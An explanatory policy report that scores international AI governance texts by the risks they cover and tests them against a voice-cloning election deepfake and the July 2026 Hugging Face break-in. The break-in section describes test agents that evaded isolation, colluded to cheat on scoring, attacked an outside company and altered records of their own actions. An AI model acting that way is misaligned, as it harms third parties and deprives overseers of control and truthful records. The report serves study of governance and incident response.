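The row for EU election laws combines the Digital Services Act, the political advertising regulation and parts of the AI Act. This row has a score only for elections, so the totals below exclude it. The remaining 23 texts have 184 scores, with an average of 0.62. Of these scores, 116 (63%) are 0 and only four are 3.

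### Which risks get a mention and which get a plan

| Risk | Texts that name it | Texts with a definite step | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination and other rights harms | 16 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Election interference and disinformation | 10 | 8 | 0.83 |
| Environmental harm | 11 | 4 | 0.65 |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 7 | 6 | 0.61 |
| Cyber misuse | 6 | 5 | 0.52 |
| CBRN misuse | 6 | 5 | 0.52 |
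| Military use | 6 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Job loss and concentrated economic power | 6 | 3 | 0.39 |

More texts mention discrimination than any other risk, but most of them include no measures to address it. Few texts mention loss of control, though all except one of those that do also include measures to address it. Which of the two risks governments seem to take more seriously therefore depends on whether one counts mentions or measures.

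The texts that cover loss of control in civilian AI have fairly few signatories. The Bletchley Declaration has the most, with 29 countries. Far more governments support the 2025 Paris statement, the New Delhi Declaration and the UN texts, but none of these mentions loss of control. Bletchley is also the only one of all these texts in which both the United States and China agreed to a specific step on loss of control outside the military.

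Only the Hiroshima and EU codes include specific measures on both elections and loss of control. The March 2024 UN resolution, the Global Digital Compact, the Council of Europe convention and the BRICS statement cover elections or disinformation but not loss of control. The Paris Call covers loss of control but not elections or disinformation.

The table's four scores of 3 all belong to the EU code, and they depend on the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, a comparison that predates the UN's scientific panel, found no international initiative that covered compliance mechanisms or emergency response. The table also shows no coverage of compliance mechanisms outside the EU.

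Some of these patterns are less certain than others because several scores were close calls. In particular, the difference in the table between loss of control and election interference depends on judgement. A more generous scorer could judge the Seoul company commitments by their evident purpose, count the Chinese and BRICS wording on human control as naming the danger, and credit the A Coruña text for its risk assessments. Ten texts would then name loss of control and eight would have a step against it, the same figures as for elections. Discrimination would still be the most frequently mentioned risk, and jobs and economic power would still rank low.

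The selection of texts also affects the averages. A short statement by two presidents counts as much as a treaty with dozens of articles, and six of the 23 texts are about military AI, which lowers the averages for other risks.

### Franklin's count of 21 instruments

Franklin's average of 0.64, across 21 instruments and 29 narrow risks, is almost the same as the 0.62 here. The similarity is partly luck, since the two comparisons use different texts and different risks.

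Franklin also sorted the 29 risks into eight groups. Of the 168 combinations of instrument and group, 58% score 0, 30% score 1, 10% score 2 and 2% score 3. Alignment and control has the highest average, at 1.04, followed by governance and institutions at 0.85 and security and conflict at 0.73. Information risks, the group closest to election interference, average 0.62. Economic risks have the lowest average, at 0.30.

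Even the top score means only that a typical instrument names the danger. Some specific alignment problems score much lower than the group as a whole. Almost no instrument provides for monitoring deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide different aims.

Franklin alone chose the instruments, designed the groups and gave the scores. Another scorer might reasonably distinguish principles from provisions differently, and with only 21 instruments, a few such decisions can noticeably change an average. Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind the scores and invited corrections, so readers can check them.

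More predictably, including company policies raises the average score for alignment and control. Franklin gave Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies 2.3 each in this area, and the EU's AI Act 1.3. On economic risks, the two company policies got 0.3 and 0.0. Without them, the alignment average would fall from 1.04 to about 0.91. That would still be the highest of the eight, so the two policies widen its lead but don't account for all of it. Removing OpenAI's policy as well would probably lower the average further.

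These company policies are not international agreements, and each company can rewrite its own. Franklin warns that their strength on technical safety gives a false impression of broad coverage, because they largely omit problems that the companies contribute to, such as market concentration. No voluntary text in the comparison, whether from a company or not, scored a 3 on anything.

### MIT's count of about 1,000 documents

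The MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model classify more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, a policy database run by CSET, a centre at Georgetown University. The model graded each document on 24 risks, using the same three levels as Hung and colleagues. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after testing five models on six documents, according to CSET's summary, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

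The risks that appear in the most documents are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The risks that appear in the fewest are the welfare of AI systems, interactions between multiple AI agents, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentrated power, and environmental harm.

One of the top five risks, "governance failure," should be ignored. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns in its *AI Governance Map* that the model did not identify this risk reliably enough for its ranking to count. The category is supposed to cover ways in which oversight might fail, so a bill that set up an AI regulator and listed its powers should not qualify. But a model could easily mark the risk as covered because of the bill's language about governance. The researchers found that the model marked risks as covered too readily in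 general, and they were still working on a systematic check of its classifications.

A bigger limitation for an international comparison is that most of the documents are American, and many are federal proposals that may never become law. The results therefore reflect what people in Washington wrote more than what governments agreed on with one another.

Hung and colleagues separated out the American part, 684 federal documents, and published the counts. These counts are useful here because several of the categories resemble the eight risks.

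| Risk, as MIT defines it | Documents that mention it | Documents with clear measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
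| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentrated power | 21 | 1 |

Misalignment, which is in Franklin's highest-scoring group, appears in under 6% of these documents, while disinformation and related harms appear in more than three times as many.

### Why the counts disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Franklin ranks risks by average score, while the MIT rankings use the number of documents. In a set of ten texts, for example, two might have enforceable rules on loss of control and score 3 each, while six mention discrimination in a sentence and score 1 each. Both risks would average 0.6 across the ten texts, but discrimination would appear in three times as many documents.

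Measured coverage depends just as much on how the categories are divided. MIT separates AI that pursues its own goals from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or copying itself. Governments often treat these as one problem, as the Seoul ministers did when they wrote of a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. Between 123 and 161 of the 684 federal documents (18% to 24%) mention at least one of the two, depending on how many mention both. That is far above the 6% that mention AI pursuing its own goals, although some of these documents are probably about people misusing a capable model rather than losing control of it.

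The two sources also differ in the documents they include. Franklin picked prominent instruments, partly for their relevance to frontier AI, so they were likely to cover alignment. AGORA includes bills on subjects such as training officials to buy AI, which are unlikely to discuss a model that resists being shut down.

Because of these differences, loss of control ranks first in Franklin's comparison, in the middle of the international table and near the bottom of the American one. No single figure can show whether governance in general gives it too much or too little attention. All three comparisons rank economic risks at or near the bottom, and that finding deserves the most confidence because the comparisons differ in almost every other way.

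### A cloned voice two days before a vote

Averages also don't show what happens in a particular case. Suppose that in mid-December 2026, two days before a vote in an EU country, a fake recording of a candidate admitting to fraud spreads on a large social network. A campaign consultant made it with a commercial voice-cloning tool.

| Instrument | Who is supposed to do what | Since | Largest penalty |
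| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act | The platform: assess and reduce election risks in advance | August 2023 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, disclosure | The consultant: say that the recording is artificial | August 2026 | €15 million, or 3% of a company's turnover if higher |
| AI Act, marking | The tool's maker: add a machine-readable mark | August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | The same |
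| Political advertising regulation | If someone pays to promote the recording: show who paid | October 2025 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU code | Developers of the most capable models: assess large-scale manipulation | August 2025, with fines under the Act since August 2026 | €15 million or 3%, under the AI Act |
| Seoul company commitments | Signatories: help users recognise AI-made audio | May 2024 | None |
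| Hiroshima code | Developers: use watermarks where feasible | October 2023 | None |
| UN resolution of March 2024 and Global Digital Compact | Governments and companies: support labels | March and September 2024 | None |
| BRICS statement | Governments: support tools that flag false content | July 2025 | None |
| Council of Europe convention | States that have joined: try to protect democratic processes | Not in force | None of its own |
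| Munich accord | Signatories: try to detect the fake and respond | 2024 only | None |

The Bletchley Declaration and the 2025 Paris statement express concern about such content but assign no one a specific task. The other 13 texts compared do not address it.

This is good coverage on paper, at least in the EU, but the duty that would help voters most directly falls on the consultant, who made the recording to deceive people and is the least likely to disclose it. The mark helps only if the tool's maker added one, nobody removed it, and the platform can read it. The platform is required only to have prepared, and a fine after the vote could not inform anyone who had heard the recording.

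Changing one detail of this example would remove much of the protection. If the consultant sent the recording by telephone, as in the New Hampshire robocall, the platform's duties would not apply, but the consultant and the tool's maker would still have duties under the AI Act. If the vote took place outside the EU, no instrument in the table would provide for a penalty.

The rules are also recent. When a fake recording of a Slovak party leader circulated before the September 2023 election, the Digital Services Act was the only one of these instruments that applied, and it had covered the largest platforms for about a month.

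### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The other test is a real event from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and some of the agents broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

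OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. In under a week, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised joint projects to cheat on the test. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had mistakenly received tasks they could not complete honestly. The agents that attacked seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents also altered parts of the records of their own actions on a small scale.

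METR had unusually good access, but its evidence has limits. The records were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR found that the report notes every removal important to its conclusions.

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the event fits loss of control better than misuse, even though the harm was a cyberattack. The loss of control was limited, since the agents' activity wound down as their runs ended.

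| Instrument | Who was supposed to do what | Since | Penalty in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act and EU code | OpenAI: assess cyber and control risks, and report serious incidents | August 2025 | None; fines became possible on 2 August 2026 |
| Seoul company commitments | OpenAI: follow its own safety framework and thresholds | May 2024 | None |
| Hiroshima code | Developers: test for hacking abilities and self-replication | October 2023 | None |
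| Bletchley and Seoul government texts | Governments: support research, testing and cooperation | November 2023 and May 2024 | None |
| China's action plan | Governments: share information about threats | July 2025 | None |
| Council of Europe convention | States that have joined: manage risks to rights, including from some tests | Not in force | None of its own |
| Paris Call | Developers: be able to shut models down | November 2026, after the event | None |

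None of the remaining texts assigned anyone a task that clearly fits this case, though the BRICS clause on making computer attacks detectable might loosely apply. Fewer instruments were relevant here than in the cloned-voice case, but there was an obvious company to hold responsible.

### Whether EU law covers the break-in

Companies whose models carry systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China required such reports for general-purpose AI.

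OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, which partly answers the complaint that the EU had to learn of it from a blog post. But lawyers and other analysts disagree about whether the law required OpenAI to report it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did, but that it might not require reports in future cases. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that even this report was required.

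Part of the difficulty is the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper (2025). A break-in that exposes a company's systems without destroying anything does not clearly meet that definition. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches is clearer, but a fine would have to be based on the Act itself.

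A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later, separate security incident known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, which leaves much of the decision to the company.

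The AI Office has since asked OpenAI for more information about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic about a model that gained access to three outside organisations. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Lawyers dispute the Act's reach, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The hardest case would probably be an incident involving only a model that its developer had never released. On 24 November, Uuk (2026) still listed the Commission's questioning of both companies among the main developments in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

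Franklin pointed out three months before the break-in that no instrument dealt coherently with agents acting unsupervised, and that no standing body could coordinate a response to an AI emergency across borders. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training taught the agents to misbehave and whether the developer's fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. None of the voluntary texts in the table gives outside investigators the right to conduct one, and METR could study the July attack because OpenAI invited it.

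## Why coverage differs, and whether attention to long-term risks reduces attention to near-term ones

At least four things might explain why the texts cover such different risks: the legal mandate of the forum, who had to agree, what had just happened in AI, and which risks existing institutions could already handle. Each explains some texts well but fails to explain others.

### Mandates and signatories

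The Council of Europe convention fits the explanation that coverage depends on an organisation's mandate. The organisation deals with human rights but not defence, and its treaty covers discrimination but not weapons. But the AI summits have no legal mandate, and their texts differ just as much. For example, the 2025 Paris statement and the 2026 Paris Call cover none of the same risks, even though they had the same host.

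When many governments must agree on a text, they usually drop whatever any of them strongly dislikes. This happened in Geneva, where Russia refused to "negotiate" rules on autonomous weapons. The Seoul summit was an exception. The small group of leaders there named no specific danger from frontier models, while ministers from almost three times as many countries described loss of control in detail.

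In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, expect that the world could split between two treaties. One, among the United States and its allies, would focus on model safety. The other, perhaps led by China, would emphasise sharing AI's benefits. They see signs of this split in the separate UN resolutions that the United States and China sponsored in 2024. The resolutions differ, but the American one is weak evidence for a bloc focused on model safety, because it is mainly about development and does not mention loss of control.

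### Recent events and existing institutions

Some agreements respond to recent events. Companies signed the Munich accord on election fakes weeks after a robocall cloned Joe Biden's voice, and the Paris Call came four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the Bletchley Declaration does not mention elections, even though a faked recording of a Slovak party leader circulated about a month before the summit.

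Governments may also leave out a risk because other talks or laws address it. Texts on civilian AI exclude military use partly because separate talks cover it. The Council of Europe's AI treaty omits cyber misuse, perhaps because the organisation's 2001 Budapest Convention already dealt with cybercrime. *International AI Institutions* (2023), a review by Maas and Villalobos, reports that many international lawyers think existing law covers AI and that states only need to recognise this.

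Discrimination is the obvious exception, since more of the AI texts name it than any other risk even though human rights treaties and national equality laws already prohibit it. Villalobos and Maas think the duties in the Council of Europe convention mostly repeat established international rules. Negotiators may find it easiest to repeat what their governments have already accepted. If so, existing law can lead them to include a risk as well as give them a reason to leave it out.

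Differences in coverage probably depend most on the combination of who had to agree and what had just happened. The Paris Call, for example, came from a small group of willing signatories soon after a serious incident. The host's aims also matter, at least at summits. But it is easy to find an explanation for a text after reading it, and the causes overlap, since a forum's mandate also affects who attends. A fifth possible explanation, which is much more disputed, is that attention to long-term risks reduces attention to near-term ones.

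### The case that catastrophe is a distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed it within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues had written *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they replied that the letter directed attention to imagined "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms that were already happening. They named three: companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

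Gebru and colleagues also argued that describing an AI system as an agent with a mind may lead people to hold the system responsible for harm instead of the company that built it. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their systems produce. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists and migrants facing automated border controls.

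*Nature*'s editors similarly argued in a 2023 editorial that talk of doomsday fuels a race between countries and lets a narrow group of technologists dominate the debate, according to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The editors also thought that portraying AI as all-powerful suits technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

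*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that stories of human extinction divert policy attention and money, and it recommends concentrating on job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The paper adds that neither an emphasis on catastrophe nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately captures what AI could do to poorer countries.

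### Testing the argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues divided the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talking about extinction. For each, they asked whether it exists, whether talking about extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

| Supposed effect | Their reply |
| --- | --- |
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
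| Executives dominate policy debates | Executives do so in many industries, and tobacco and energy firms did it while playing risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Present failures worry them too; Google took an image generator offline over biased and historically inaccurate pictures |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

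The paper concludes that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported, though it acknowledges that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning its training data, while one worried about loss of control might think this achieves little. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not from a neutral party.

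The California example is out of date. The state has since passed SB 53, a law on frontier models, while a federal court has struck down a Californian deepfake law on free speech grounds. These changes still aren't evidence that attention to extinction risk distracts from near-term risks, because the court's objection was unrelated to extinction.

The second reply in the table is less convincing for international meetings. Three of the four people who briefed the UN Security Council on AI in September 2026 ran AI companies, and none represented the workers or migrants Gebru and colleagues had in mind. So the critics are right that discussing extreme risks can give company leaders a prominent place. But those executives asked governments for new requirements, which does little to weaken the case for regulation.

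### The case for working on both

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division between the near-term and long-term camps a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies, because research directions and collaborations that begin now could greatly affect later outcomes. For example, if every company builds its products around models that nobody can inspect, a government that wants inspections ten years later will have to change a whole industry. They also argued that people working on present harms could learn from long-range forecasting.

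Some measures can address both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The pause letter also recommended watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. Gebru and colleagues agreed with this recommendation, a remedy for one of the harms they said the letter failed to address. Requirements to report incidents could cover both a chatbot that misinforms voters and an agent that escapes from a test.

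*Bridging the gap* proposes that the two camps cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. One group might support outside audits of models because it fears biased decisions, and another because it fears deception by the models. This works only where the same measure addresses both concerns. An audit that checks a hiring program for bias, for example, will not show whether a model can copy itself to another server.

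The case for early action also rests on the size of the possible loss. Price (2024, *Big bang, low bar*) criticised *Nature* for neglecting the basic safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure with the space shuttle, while its engineers estimated the actual risk at about one in 100. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten the human species.

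One objection is that anyone could then demand attention for a far-fetched danger by making it sound terrible enough. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but how many hours a summit should spend on it also depends on whether those hours would achieve anything. Price does not want long-term risks to displace near-term ones, and recommends that one community work on both.

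### How smaller harms could become a catastrophe

Both sides usually assume that present harms and existential risks are different things. Kasirzadeh (2024) questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* by distinguishing two routes to disaster. On the "decisive" route, a single extremely capable system causes a sudden catastrophe. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

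The accumulative route has four stages. AI systems cause local disruptions, the effects spread through connected parts of society, they reinforce one another, and society eventually passes a threshold beyond which it can no longer correct itself. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040:

1. Years of deepfakes, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses have left people distrustful and economies fragile.
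2. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents.
3. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse.
4. People who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order, and unrest spreads.
5. Governments occupied with crises at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that existing AI could make other existential risks worse.

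Critics might say that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Critics might also say that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this is a reason to build better monitoring, and suggests testing the idea of such a collapse with computer simulations. Until someone does, the 2040 story only illustrates how it might happen, and its likelihood remains unknown.

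For the decisive route, Kasirzadeh recommends central control like that used to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, with international monitoring and strict rules for developers. For the accumulative route, separate bodies would monitor fields such as finance and elections and share their findings. Few existing texts provide for anything like this, though the G7 does ask developers in its Hiroshima code to consider chain reactions that spread from a single event.

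If Kasirzadeh is right, work on disinformation or cyberattacks is also work on existential risk, which removes some of the rivalry but not all of it. Harms that weaken whole societies take priority under this argument, so a biased program that rejects a few thousand job applicants might still rank low. Those applicants deserve protection whether or not their treatment could contribute to a collapse.

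### What the survey experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

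The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

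The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance could produce such a result, allowing for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
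| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. In the third experiment, participants in general thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

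One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so chance is a plausible explanation for the earlier result. But the third experiment included no Britons, so it was not an exact repeat.

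In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also found that present harms hold people's attention. They tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that messages about nearby problems, such as disrupted jobs and mental health, raise concern about AI. A politician seeking votes therefore has good reason to keep talking about these problems.

### What public opinion cannot show about negotiators

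The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a frightening headline makes people worry less about bias. But they measured reactions to a handful of headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, while diplomats with two days to finish a text have to leave things out.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the survey results do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. For example, a government could assign its few AI specialists to the risk of biological weapons even while most of its voters worried about jobs.

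Successive drafts, meeting agendas, budgets and staff lists would provide better evidence. It would support the critics if negotiators had removed a clause on elections from a draft when they added one on loss of control, especially if delegates confirmed that they had traded one for the other. The closest case among the summits is Seoul, where governments left election interference out of their statements after discussing it at Bletchley. But the companies had signed the Munich accord between the two summits, so governments may have thought the subject was already being addressed.

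### One broad treaty or several narrow ones

If risks compete for negotiators' time, it matters whether governments discuss them together. Villalobos and Maas compare a separate treaty for each problem with a worldwide framework convention on AI. States joining the convention would first accept its aims and some general duties, and set up a regular conference and a secretariat. They would then add detailed agreements called protocols, perhaps one on testing models and another on deepfakes. The UN's climate convention works this way.

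A framework agreement could let countries with different priorities bargain. A government that wanted access to AI could accept safety rules in return for a commitment to share the technology's benefits. States could also wait for better evidence before writing the protocols, whereas a detailed treaty might lock in today's guesses for decades. Governments could still pass national laws that go beyond the framework's general duties.

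But states can also treat a vague minimum as all they need to do, and protocols are often slow to follow.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between their entry into force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
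| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

Ozone is the encouraging exception, with less than three years between the framework agreement and its protocol. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states tend to choose a framework when they are already deadlocked, so the protocols are likely to be difficult to negotiate too. Separate treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to have more specific duties and stronger mechanisms for carrying them out. For instance, the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states to accept safeguards.

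Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid, in which the main treaty would contain detailed duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. The treaty would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and an international body would start checking compliance at once. Access to markets or to some of AI's benefits could depend on following the rules.

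This answers much of the objection about delay, but it requires more agreement than governments have shown. Villalobos and Maas suggest that the treaty could ban developing highly advanced systems that might be misaligned, but even the Paris Call, which a small and willing group signed, contains no such limit. The United States has also rejected new global structures for AI. General duties don't guarantee quick ratification either, as the Council of Europe's treaty shows.

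Who drafts a treaty also affects which countries join it. India has not joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and Brazil did not join until 2022, partly because neither had helped to negotiate it. If only the countries with leading AI companies drafted a treaty on loss of control, other countries might likewise stay out or join late, although a small group would probably finish drafting sooner.

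Separate agreements would prevent a dispute over disinformation from delaying rules on escaped AI agents. They could also leave some risks without an agreement, most obviously job loss, which few existing texts address. A hybrid could reduce both problems if each protocol could take effect independently. Incident reporting would be a sensible place to start, because China's action plan and the Paris Call both favour sharing information about threats, and one reporting system could cover both near-term and long-term risks.
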